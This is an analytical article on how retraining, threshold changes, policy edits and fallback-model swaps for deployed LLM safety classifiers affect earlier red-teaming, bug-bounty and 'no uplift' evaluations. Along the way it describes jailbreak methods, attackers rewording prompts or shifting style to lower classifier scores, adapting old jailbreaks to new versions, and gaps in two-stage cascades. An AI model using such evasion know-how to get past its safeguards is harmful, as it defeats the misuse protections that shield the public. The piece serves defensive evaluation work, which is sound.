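# How updates to deployed safety classifiers affect earlier safeguard evaluations

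## Safety classifiers and the evaluations that include them

A safety classifier is an automated system that flags or blocks harmful requests to an AI model, or harmful answers from it. Some are separate programs, while others read the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing each word. Developers of large language models use classifiers against misuse in areas such as biological weapons and hacking, where a single detailed answer could help someone do serious damage. Developers also train the models to refuse such requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around the refusals. When a classifier is in place, an attacker has to get past it as well as the model's refusals.

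Some companies build safety classifiers only for their own products. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are guard models, which are safety classifiers made from language models, and other developers can put them in front of their own systems. A moderation endpoint is a hosted service that does a similar job, returning category labels or scores for the text a customer sends.

Before a release, a developer may test the model and its classifiers together and use the results to argue that the safeguards will keep misuse low. Developers then retrain the classifiers, change their thresholds and rewrite the rules behind them, sometimes without changing the model. After each change, it is unclear how much of the earlier testing still applies.

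### The path of one request

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model that Anthropic released to the public on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserves for vetted partners and runs with fewer safeguards. Suppose a user asks Fable 5 to turn a known browser bug into a working exploit.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes a two-stage check on requests like this. A probe on the model's activations screens all traffic, and anything suspicious goes to a trained classifier, which is itself a language model. Anthropic modeled the design on its earlier work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the details of such a system, built for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

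The probe is about as simple as a detector can be. At each token (a word or piece of a word) it multiplies the activations by a set of learned weights and adds a constant:

z = w · a + b

A high probe score, z, means that the text so far resembles the harmful exchanges in the training data. A single odd token can make z spike, so the system uses a running average. The probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion operations for a small separate classifier.

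When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second stage, which in the Sonnet system is a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score mixes the two:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 1.0 and the classifier gives −2.0, the combined score is −0.35. With a cutoff at zero, the exchange would continue even though the probe's score alone is above the cutoff.

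This lets the designers make the first stage more sensitive, since a false alarm there triggers a second check, not a refusal. They tested the system for a month, ending on January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic. In a shadow deployment, classifiers score real traffic without affecting the answers. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, so roughly one in 110 escalations ended in a flag.

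The same classifier scores the prompt alone, then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the model writes. It would probably flag a direct request for an exploit at the prompt. A request split into innocent-looking pieces might pass that first check but be flagged partway through the answer, once the model has put the pieces together.

If no classifier flags the request, the user gets Fable 5's answer, which may still be a refusal if the model's training leads it to decline. If a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the app sends it to a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) and tells the user. This rerouting is called a fallback. The Messages API, which developers build on, blocks the request by default and returns a coded reason, but developers can opt in to a fallback.

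At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. This figure and the earlier 0.05% measure different things, because a session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers cover a much wider range of requests, including most requests about biology and chemistry.

The exchange also leaves a record. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests, which a check on one conversation can miss. People may also review the record. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cites Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where authorized employees assess flagged content that the automated system could not resolve. Old logs can also reveal what a classifier misses.

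OpenAI layers its defenses in much the same way. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, classifiers around the model (some of which read activations), and offline abuse detection.

### What an update can change

The classifier configuration is everything that determines what the system blocks. Most updates change one or more of the threshold, the weights and the classifier policy.

A classifier flags or blocks requests that score above a threshold. Changing the threshold doesn't change the scores, but lowering it catches more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" of probably benign requests that the classifiers block anyway, which the company made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A developer can widen such a margin by lowering the threshold or by labeling more borderline requests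 as harmful in the training data.

Retraining changes a classifier's weights and therefore its scores. Its effects are less predictable because a new version can catch some requests that the old one missed and miss others that the old one caught, even if both catch the same number overall. Anthropic retrained Fable 5's cyber classifier in June 2026 to stop one reported bypass, and accepted more false alarms on routine coding.

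The classifier policy is the written rules for what the classifier should block. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use such as exploit development, low-risk dual use such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign work such as debugging. Fable 5's classifiers should block the first two groups, and in practice they also block a large fraction of the low-risk dual-use requests. The browser exploit is high-risk dual use, so under the policy the classifiers should block it even if the person asking is a professional tester. If Anthropic later moved exploit development to a permitted group, the same request would get an answer, and that would not count as a miss.

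How easily developers can change one of these parts without changing the others depends on the type of classifier. Some developers prompt a language model with instructions about what to flag, so they can change the policy by editing the text, without changing the weights. For a classifier trained on examples generated from a constitution, a new policy requires new examples and retraining, which changes the weights. Probes read the main model's activations, and the Frontier Model Forum points out that developers generally have to retrain them for each new version of that model.

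The rest of the configuration can also change, including the rule that combines the scores, the traffic the classifiers cover and the fallback. In the apps, Fable 5 falls back to the most recent Claude Opus model, so a new Opus release changes what a blocked user receives even if the classifiers stay the same.

### Counting the errors

Take 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful under the policy in force. These counts are invented for illustration:

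| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%. A false positive is a benign item that the classifier flags. Here the classifier flags 99 benign requests, so the false positive rate is 1% of benign requests. Because benign requests are so much more common than harmful ones, they still make up more than half of the 189 flagged requests.

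Published figures are often flag rates, where the flag rate is the share of all traffic flagged (1.89% in the table). A developer can measure the flag rate directly on a running system, whereas recall and the false positive rate require someone to decide which requests were really harmful. The 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues report for Sonnet 4.5 is a flag rate, so by itself it doesn't show how many harmful requests got through.

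They used benign data to set the thresholds in their experiments. For most comparisons, they set each classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how many attacks succeeded. Giving every classifier the same false alarm rate makes the comparison fair, since any classifier can reach perfect recall by flagging everything.

### What a test includes

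A safety result can describe the model alone, the classifier alone or the whole system, and these results can differ widely for the same product.

Some evaluations test the model without its classifiers. Anthropic ran its cyber capability evaluations on Mythos 5 with safeguards off to measure what the underlying model could do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the main model without its production safeguards, and OpenAI notes that this "only measures one layer of robustness."

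Evaluators can test a classifier alone by running it on stored exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues replayed about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work had not been used to train classifiers, and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point in the answer. Their best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. Such replays are good for comparing two classifiers on the same material, but they don't include attackers rewording their prompts after being blocked.

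A system-level assessment tests the model together with its safeguards, as users encounter them. It can reveal failures in how the parts interact even when each works well alone, while testing the parts separately makes it easier to locate a weakness. System-level results also include responses from the fallback model. On cyber tasks, the classifiers fired so consistently that Fable 5 performed almost exactly like its fallback, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reported no separate cyber capability scores for Fable 5.

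A reader therefore needs to know which of these a number describes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's successor from September, says each section will state whether the company evaluated the model with or without the extra safeguards. That is good practice, but a label like "with safeguards" doesn't identify which version of the classifiers was running.

### Kinds of safeguard evidence

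Safeguard evidence is the set of test results a developer uses to support a claim that its safeguards keep misuse below some level. There are several kinds of safeguard evidence, and they measure different things.

Fixed prompt sets are the easiest evaluations to repeat. Anthropic's standard set covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, with harmful prompts to measure unsafe answers and benign ones to measure needless refusals. The resulting rates on known prompts are useful for comparing versions as long as the prompts and grading stay the same, but they can overstate how much newer systems have improved. OpenAI built its fixed jailbreak set by having attacker models target past GPT models, so it expected those older models to do worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check whether the new model had only learned to resist the attackers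 used in training.

Automated attackers adapt to the defenses they encounter. Anthropic's attacking agent can work on a target for up to 400 turns and rewind the conversation after a block to try another route. OpenAI gives its attackers a budget of n attempts and counts a success for the defender only if all of them fail. This standard is much harder to meet than an average. If attempts are independent and a system resists each one with 99% probability, its chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure, so the true figure could well be lower.

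Expert adversarial testing measures how much time and skill it takes to get past the safeguards. Developers most fear finding a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across most harmful tasks in a domain. Anthropic expects Fable 5's cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it does not claim that they rule out a universal jailbreak.

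Bug bounties pay outsiders for jailbreaks and so collect many more attempts from a wider range of people. Cunningham and colleagues logged about 198,000 attempts against their final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants found no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. A bounty can miss universal jailbreaks, however. Participants also found none in an earlier version of the same system, but experts working outside the program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty measures what its participants can do under its rules, and a stronger attacker may have better tools or more patience. For this reason, many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real adversaries to have.

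Production monitoring is the only one of these methods that observes real users. It can track flag rates, new styles of attack and how often interventions work, and it can detect when protection weakens as attackers learn. Reviewers can search the logs for harmful requests that nobody flagged, but they cannot count the ones they never find, so monitoring gives at best a rough estimate of recall.

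### A snapshot of early June

Any evidence gathered with the classifiers in place applies to one configuration of them. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic writes that system prompts and classifier configurations vary between products and "are updated on a different cadence than model releases." It therefore calls the results in that part of the card a point-in-time snapshot as of early June 2026.

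Anthropic expected the evaluation to become outdated. It had prioritized robustness and coverage over precision to launch sooner, and said it would refine the classifiers afterward. Three weeks later, it had a newly trained cyber classifier in place, and it has since moved the boundary of the biology classifiers to let many more benign requests through.

*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a commentary on independent tests of the model, argues that a score taken without the classifiers describes a model the public cannot use, while a score taken with them describes "a moving target," because Anthropic can retune them at any time. Retuning is a bigger problem for safety results than for capability scores. A change of a few points in a coding score may inconvenience a customer, but the conclusion that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 depends on the classifiers.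 A developer who wants to keep relying on that conclusion after an update needs some reason to think that the new version still blocks what the old one did.

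## Tracing which results depend on the classifier

Before a developer decides what to test again, it has to know which earlier results depended on the parts of the configuration that are about to change. Some results don't depend on the classifiers, while others that seem to describe only the model also depend on a threshold or the choice of fallback.

Tracing which results depend on the classifier starts with the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. Its top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a set level. Narrower claims support it, for example that the test requests resemble what real attackers would ask and that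 the evaluated safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones. Each line of argument ends in evidence, such as a red-team result or an expert's judgment.

The developer turns this list into a dependency map by noting which classifier configuration the testers used for each piece of evidence. If nobody recorded the configuration, the developer can't tell whether an update affects the result, so it is safest to assume that it does.

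The kind of argument a claim belongs to also helps show whether it depends on the classifier. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rest on a model's inability to do something dangerous from those that rest on mitigations. A classifier update can't make the underlying model more capable, so it doesn't affect a true inability argument. But a claim that a product "cannot" help with hacking may be a mitigation argument, if only a classifier stops the product from helping.

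Engineers who work on physical systems follow a similar rule. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other machines that act in the world, ties every claim to one system configuration and says nobody should assume the evidence is still valid after a material change. The old result may still be right, but someone has to show why it is.

### What to record

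A usable record of the classifier configuration would include at least these items:

- The version of every classifier in the chain and, for a probe, the base model whose activations it learned to read. In one bug bounty, Anthropic put Fable 5's cyber classifier on Opus 4.8 with a probe trained on the same data but on that model's activations. It called the two systems similar but "not identical."
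- The version of the classifier policy.
- Every threshold, any averaging over tokens, and the rule that combines the scores.
- The traffic covered. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. Exemptions for vetted users belong here too.
- The product and cloud platform. Anthropic's August biology update reached its own apps and developer platform first, with Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry to follow, so for a while the same model could have different classifiers in different places.
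- The fallback for each category of request. On Fable models it is currently Opus 5 for biology, chemistry and frontier AI development, and Opus 4.8 for offensive hacking. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning have no fallback.
- The fallback model's own safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a second layer: Opus 5 has cyber classifiers that can send a request on to Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 has safety systems of its own.
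- The main model and its system prompt. In its launch tests of harmful requests on claude.ai, Anthropic used a near-final version of the prompt, and small wording changes there can alter what the model refuses.

Anthropic says it is factoring account trust into its safeguards on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. If account trust affects blocking, a tester's account could be treated differently from a new customer's, so the record should include which kind of account the testers used.

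### The "no uplift" conclusion for Fable 5

Take Anthropic's conclusion that Fable 5 gives attackers no uplift, or extra help, on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8.

Some of the evidence comes from ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each vulnerability, the model receives a vulnerable build and the patch that fixes it, and has up to 300 turns to write an exploit. Automatic checks award up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Anthropic ran the model on each vulnerability five times in each of two modes, for a total of 410 episodes. In the second mode, the test software prompted the model to keep trying if it stopped early.

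Here is the argument with its dependencies marked:

| Claim | Evidence | Configuration it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying model is far better at exploits than Opus 4.8 | An average of 10.75 milestones for Mythos 5, against 5.56 for Opus 4.8 | None, since safeguards were off |
| The classifiers detect this kind of work | They flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after 27 turns on average | Launch versions of the probe, classifier, thresholds and policy |
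| A flagged user gets Opus 4.8's help at most | The fallback setting | Opus 4.8 as the cyber fallback |
| Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 | The three claims above | All of the above |

The result in the first row would still hold after any classifier update. It is also why the other rows matter, because without the classifiers Fable 5 would perform like Mythos 5.

A rough formula shows how the conclusion depends on the rest. Let p be the share of episodes the classifiers flag, M the main model's score without classifiers and B the fallback's score. If flagged episodes score like the fallback and the rest like the main model, then

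uplift = (1 − p) × (M − B)

With the launch figures, the uplift is (3/410) × (10.75 − 5.56), or about 0.04 milestones, which is negligible. If a new classifier flagged only 90% of the episodes, the uplift would be about 0.5 milestones, even though the model had not changed.

The formula leaves out the turns before the classifier flags the conversation, 27 on average, when Fable 5 is doing the work. After a fallback, Opus continues in the same conversation, so it might inherit useful progress from the stronger model. The Hacker News (2026) describes an internal evaluation in which the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks. That is reassuring, but Anthropic had set Fable 5 to block there instead of falling back, and the evaluation didn't include attempts to evade the safeguards. The result doesn't show how much a weaker model could do with a stronger model's first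 27 turns. An ExploitBench score for Fable 5 with its fallback running would answer that question directly, but the system card doesn't give one.

Replacing the fallback model can also invalidate the argument, even if no classifier changes. Opus 5 came out later in the summer, and Anthropic found that it had stronger cyber capabilities than Opus 4.8. On a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser, Opus 4.8 produced a full exploit in 8.8% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. If Anthropic had kept sending blocked hacking requests to the newest Opus model, they would have gone to Opus 5, and the comparison with Opus 4.8 would have failed. Opus 5's own cyber classifiers might have caught most of those requests, but then the conclusion would depend on a second set of classifiers. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the cyber fallback and moved only the other categories to Opus 5.

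In September, Anthropic drew the same conclusion about Fable 5.1 in nearly the same words, again with Opus 4.8 as the baseline. By then it had narrowed the cyber policy to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. According to the new card, the classifiers consistently fire across all the cyber capability evaluations, though the ExploitBench results don't include a count of flagged episodes. The card also reports a new test in which the classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples in the blocked categories.

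That supports the conclusion reasonably well for exploit writing, but the conclusion no longer follows for finding bugs in source code, because Fable 5.1 now does that work itself. On OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's test of finding and exploiting bugs in open-source software, Mythos 5.1 caused at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, while Opus 4.8 had done so on 61.5% of targets. Anthropic could repair the claim by limiting it to blocked tasks, or by comparing Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, which is also public, is also allowed to search source code, and scored 79.4%. Either claim would be reasonable, but different from the one made in June.

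### Which results survive which change

The same reasoning applies to other kinds of evidence. In the table below, "stands" means the old result still supports the claim. "Re-run" means the developer can repeat the same test to get a new figure. "Lapsed" means repeating the old inputs isn't enough, and the claim needs new attackers or a new argument. The entries in each column apply only if nothing else changes.

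| Evidence | Threshold lowered | Threshold raised | Retrained | Policy narrowed | Fallback replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model tested without classifiers | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Recall on stored harmful exchanges | Stands | Re-run | Re-run | Re-run | Stands |
| False positives on stored benign traffic | Re-run | Stands | Re-run | Re-run | Stands |
| Whole-system answers to fixed prompts | Re-run | Re-run | Re-run | Re-run | Re-run |
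| Automated attackers | Stands | Re-run | Re-run | Re-run | Re-run |
| Expert red-teaming and bug bounties | Stands | Lapsed | Lapsed | Lapsed | Re-run |
| Live flag rates | Re-run | Re-run | Re-run | Re-run | Stands |
| No uplift over a named fallback model | Stands | Lapsed | Lapsed | Lapsed | Lapsed |

Some of the "stands" entries hold only as bounds. If the developer lowers a threshold, the old recall figure is a minimum, because the classifier still catches everything it caught before. If the developer raises the threshold, the old false positive rate is a maximum. A developer that stored the classifier's scores along with its decisions can recompute both figures for any threshold without running the classifier again.

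Expert red-teaming is the most fragile evidence, because replaying the old prompts against a retrained classifier can't show how long the same experts would now need to find a new attack. Replay is more informative for a new fallback, because the developer can send it the requests that the classifiers blocked and check its responses. If the new fallback is much stronger than the old one, I would not rely on replay alone, since attackers will start targeting the fallback.

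Whole-system results need a re-run in every column because the answers come from two models, the main model and its fallback. This row also includes capability scores for the shipped product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the commentary on independent tests of Fable 5, shows a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark. This means that outside testers who thought they were measuring Fable 5 on ProgramBench were largely measuring the fallback model.

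Real updates often fall in several columns at once, in which case the developer should use the worst mark among them. For its August biology update, Anthropic rewrote the policy to exempt benign uses and retrained the classifier, and by then Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the biology fallback. By this rule, very little of the launch evidence about Fable 5's biology classifiers carries over by itself, apart from the tests of the underlying model.

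### When a stricter update preserves old results

If the new version is stricter than the old one, developers can take a shortcut and assume that evidence that the old one was safe enough still applies. They can sometimes prove this assumption, but otherwise it is only a guess.

Suppose a classifier gives each exchange x a score s(x) and blocks it if the score is above a threshold t. If the developer lowers the threshold to t′, any exchange with s(x) > t also has s(x) > t′, so the new version blocks everything the old one did and possibly more. An attack that gets through the new version would also have got through the old one. The developer can conclude this without a new test, provided that the scores, the combination rule and the covered traffic stay the same.

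Retraining replaces s with a new function, and the proof no longer holds because the new version may miss requests that the old one stopped (negative flips). For example, the cyber classifier that Anthropic retrained in June may not block everything the launch version blocked, even though most people would call it stricter because it blocks the reported bypass over 99% of the time and raises more false alarms. The better evidence is that government researchers tested both versions and judged both to be extremely strong.

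A developer who wants the guarantee back can keep the old classifier running and block a request if either version flags it. The combined system blocks everything the old one did, but it also has the false positives of both classifiers and costs more to run. It is therefore probably most useful as a temporary measure while testers evaluate the new version.

Even a lower threshold has side effects that the proof doesn't cover. For example, it may flag more requests than human reviewers can read. In the invented example from earlier, the classifier flags 189 requests a day, of which 90 are harmful. If reviewers can read 200 a day, they see every flagged request. Suppose a lower threshold catches 95 harmful requests but also flags 5% of the benign ones, for a total of 590. If reviewers pick at random, they will see about 32 of the harmful requests, down from 90. Any part of the safety case that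 relies on human review, such as banning accounts, is then weaker, even though the classifier's recall has gone up. Sorting the queue by score would recover much of the loss, but the developer would have to check that.

With a fallback, a blocked request may now go to another model instead of being refused, and that model might answer a request that the main model would have declined. The proof covers only what the classifier blocks, so it gives no assurance about the other model's answers.

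More false alarms also lead legitimate users to request more exemptions and create more reason to loosen the rules later. The August update cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% in testing, so evidence from an unusually strict launch configuration may soon be out of date.

I find the stricter-update argument convincing for a threshold change, as long as somebody checks the review queue and the fallback answers. For a retrained classifier, it is a reason to expect good test results, but the developer still has to run the tests.

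### Evidence from earlier classifiers

Developers also carry results from one version to the next before a system launches. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes the case for the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Part of the evidence came from people attacking earlier classifiers that Anthropic never deployed.

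In a public challenge, participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. An automatic grader compared each answer with a rubric, and participants could see the results. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the mean was 50. Progress stayed slow even for people who already had a working method. After seven questions, the last one took them at least three more hours of active effort.

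The successful answers were also less detailed than those of a model with no safeguards. On the sixth question, for example, jailbroken answers averaged 6.0 rubric points, compared with 9.6 for unrestricted answers. Anthropic notes that attackers moved on as soon as they passed, which may explain part of the gap. An earlier study with 405 invited participants and more than 3,000 hours of attacks found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

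Anthropic disclosed that its production classifiers were smaller than the ones red-teamers had attacked and that it was aiming for a lower false positive rate. Both changes could make the deployed system easier to bypass, and Anthropic wrote that it could not guarantee equal robustness. In the terms of the table above, the new system was retrained and probably more permissive with borderline requests, so the red-teaming results no longer applied to it.

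Anthropic compared the two systems on the same stored attacks, which came from a bug bounty on an early version and had each drawn out at least half the detail of an unrestricted answer. The earlier system, which had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming, scored 93.1%, and the release candidate scored 98.3%. In a separate test, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions to make about 10,000 examples, and the release candidate blocked 99.7% of them.

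This is a sensible way to compare versions, and the improvement is large. If those scores are block rates, the share of attacks that got through fell from 6.9% to 1.7%. But the people who wrote those attacks were adapting to an older system, and nobody in this comparison was adapting to the new one. The totals also don't show how many of the remaining misses the earlier system would have blocked. The comparison supports the claim that the new classifiers handle old attacks better, but gives much weaker support to the claim that a skilled person would still need about 50 hours.

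Anthropic relied on the comparison and also had people attack the release candidates through its bug bounty and other red-teaming. They found several jailbreaks, for which Anthropic says it had effective fixes. These attacks are direct evidence about the new classifiers, but the figures of 33 and 50 hours still come from tests of the old ones.

Developers will be increasingly tempted to reuse test results from earlier versions, because retraining a classifier is much faster than expert testing. In the same report, Anthropic estimates that it can produce a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one or two hours. A developer that updates at that pace can't wait for a 50-hour attack on every version. Attackers can also reuse their earlier work. One outside team took five days to adapt a jailbreak from an earlier version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards to the launch configuration.

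### A safety case that expects updates

Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Because a safety case tied to one version would be out of date within a day, they evaluate the whole system, including the daily retraining.

A red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could use it on every test question before the next patch, whereas a real novice would benefit from only a few answers a day. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the test system patch itself every 24 hours or after three successful harmful requests, whichever comes first. Their safety case includes a separate claim that this setup is a conservative stand-in for the deployed system, based on expert judgment that novices gain nothing from more than three answers a day. If that judgment is wrong, the faster patching makes the test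 system look safer than the deployed one.

Their risk model also makes the dependency on classifiers easy to see. It uses this equation:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests an attacker needs answered, and Q is how many they would make per week with an unguarded model. E(r) is the extra time needed to get those r requests past the safeguards. The function p_pre gives the chance of success after a given time without safeguards, and p_post gives the same chance with them. In this formula, safeguards change only how long it takes to get the answers, not how much the answers help.

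Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker needs 60 answers and makes 10 requests a week, so the work takes 6 weeks without safeguards. If evading the safeguards adds 20 weeks, the attacker needs 26 weeks to reach the same chance of success. If a bad update cuts the extra time to 4 weeks, the total falls to 10 weeks, and many more people are willing to spend 10 weeks than 26. A classifier update directly changes only one input to the risk model, E(r). The estimates of how many people will try, how much damage a success would do and how capable the AI model is without safeguards can stay the same.

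To keep E(r) current, the developer continues red-teaming throughout the deployment and commits to fixing any problem within a month. Clymer and colleagues check that deadline by simulating a sudden failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, because each attacker still needs a long time to act on the answers. A bad classifier update would be a milder failure, so in this setting the developer could tolerate one if it noticed quickly.

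The calculation depends on the threat being slow. Clymer and colleagues say their approach doesn't work for harms that need only a few requests or a few days, where a month of weakened protection could be far too long. Some cyberattacks may fall into this group.

Their safety case also claims that the safeguards will stay in place "or improved." They support this with the developer's own procedures and the view that no outsider is likely to be both able and willing to remove the safeguards. Neither shows that a given night's retraining made the classifier better. The continuing red-team exercise might eventually reveal a bad patch, but a developer that updates every day also needs to quickly compare the old and new versions before the new one goes live.

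## What new thresholds, retraining and new policies do to protection

A classifier update can improve average results and still let through attacks that the old version stopped. A new policy changes which decisions count as errors, so reported recall can stay the same while the system answers requests it used to block. Updating the model whose activations a classifier reads can also change protection, even if the classifier itself stays the same.

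### A threshold raised from 2.0 to 2.5

Take an invented classifier whose scores for benign requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), while its scores for harmful requests follow N(4,1). At a threshold of 2.0, halfway between the two means, it makes both kinds of error equally often. Users complain about false alarms, and the developer raises the threshold to 2.5:

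| Threshold | False positives | Misses | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.28% | 2.28% | 21% |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 6.68% | 50% |

On a day with 9,900 benign requests and 100 harmful ones, the higher threshold spares about 164 benign requests and lets through about four more harmful ones. For most kinds of content that is a good trade. But attackers can try again after a block. If attempts are independent and each gets past the classifier with probability m, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

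1 − (1 − m)^n

With ten attempts, tripling the miss rate turns a one-in-five chance into an even one.

Each failed attempt also leaves a flag that reviewers can act on. On average, an attacker fails 43 times before the first success at the lower threshold and 14 times at the higher one. At the higher threshold, a developer that bans accounts for repeated flags would therefore have about a third as many flags to act on before the first success.

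In practice, ten rewordings of one request share a topic and often a trick, so the classifier tends to give them similar scores. Suppose half the variance in the scores of harmful requests comes from the request itself and half from the wording, which the attacker changes each time. The miss rate for a single attempt stays the same, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds falls to about 13% at the lower threshold and 31% at the higher one.

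Learning from blocked prompts has the opposite effect, because the attacker's prompts no longer come from the same distribution as the test set. Suppose an attacker finds a writing style that lowers the scores of harmful prompts by one point on average, to N(3,1). The miss rate is then 16% at the lower threshold and 31% at the higher one, and the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 82% and 98%, respectively. The table's figures are useful for comparing the two thresholds, but they are poor forecasts of what a determined attacker would achieve.

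### When two stages must both flag

Many systems block a request only if a cheap first stage and a stronger second stage both flag it. Let r₁ be the recall of the first stage, and let r₂ be the share of harmful requests that the second stage flags among those it receives. Then

system recall = r₁ × r₂

If the first stage catches 99% of harmful requests and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches about 94% overall. Suppose the developer then raises the first stage's threshold to reduce computing costs, and its recall drops to 90%. If the second stage still catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives, the system now catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage couldn't raise that above 90%.

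A developer who has only tested each stage separately doesn't know r₂, because the second stage receives only the requests that the first stage flags. If each stage catches 95% of the same test set, the system catches 90% if the two stages miss entirely different requests and 95% if they miss the same ones.

In an earlier cascade, which had a small language model as its first stage instead of a probe, Cunningham and colleagues set only the second threshold by its flag rate on WildChat. They set the first low enough to flag the vast majority of their internal red-teaming examples. That first stage escalated about 10% of traffic, nearly twice the later probe's share. Red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries against the earlier cascade, a higher rate than for the later system, where they found one. These counts are too small to show that the later system protects better,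 but they give no sign that it protects less well because it escalates less traffic.

Unfamiliar attacks are a particular problem for a first stage that uses little compute. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of simple text rules, a classifier based on word frequencies and a small neural model. They tested it on attacks from five sources held out of training. The word-frequency classifier labelled 72% of these attacks benign with high confidence, so they never reached the neural model, and improving that model would not have caught them. Slightly lowering the word-frequency classifier's threshold would have caught few of them, because their scores were far from it.

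### What retraining gains and loses

Suppose a developer retrains a classifier and runs both versions on 1,000 harmful prompts. The old one catches 950 and the new one 960:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 920 | 30 | 950 |
| Old version missed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The 30 prompts that only the old version caught are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the problem, defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test items that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which is 3% here. The developer can use a statistical test to check whether the net gain of ten is more than luck, but whatever the result, the new version still misses those 30 prompts, which make up three-quarters of all its misses.

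How much these prompts matter depends on what they have in common. Thirty unrelated prompts may be of little use to an attacker. But if all 30 use the same trick, the update may have reopened a jailbreak that the developer thought it had closed, and anyone who kept notes on earlier attempts could find it by repeating them.

Totals don't show this. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) distinguishes negative flips from forgetting. It defines forgetting as the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate, which is the share of items that went from wrong to right. In the example, forgetting is 3% − 4% = −1%, so by that measure there was none. A version that corrected errors on ten prompts and introduced no new ones would get the same score.

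Some common ways of updating a classifier are more likely to cause flips. One is to fine-tune the original pretrained model again on the old and new data together, which *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) warns leads to a high negative flip rate. Even with nearly the same training data, a new training run can put the boundary in a different place. Developers of guard models also regularly add new categories, and according to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), flips are most likely in updates that do this, because items then sit closer to a boundary and a slight shift can reverse even a confident decision.

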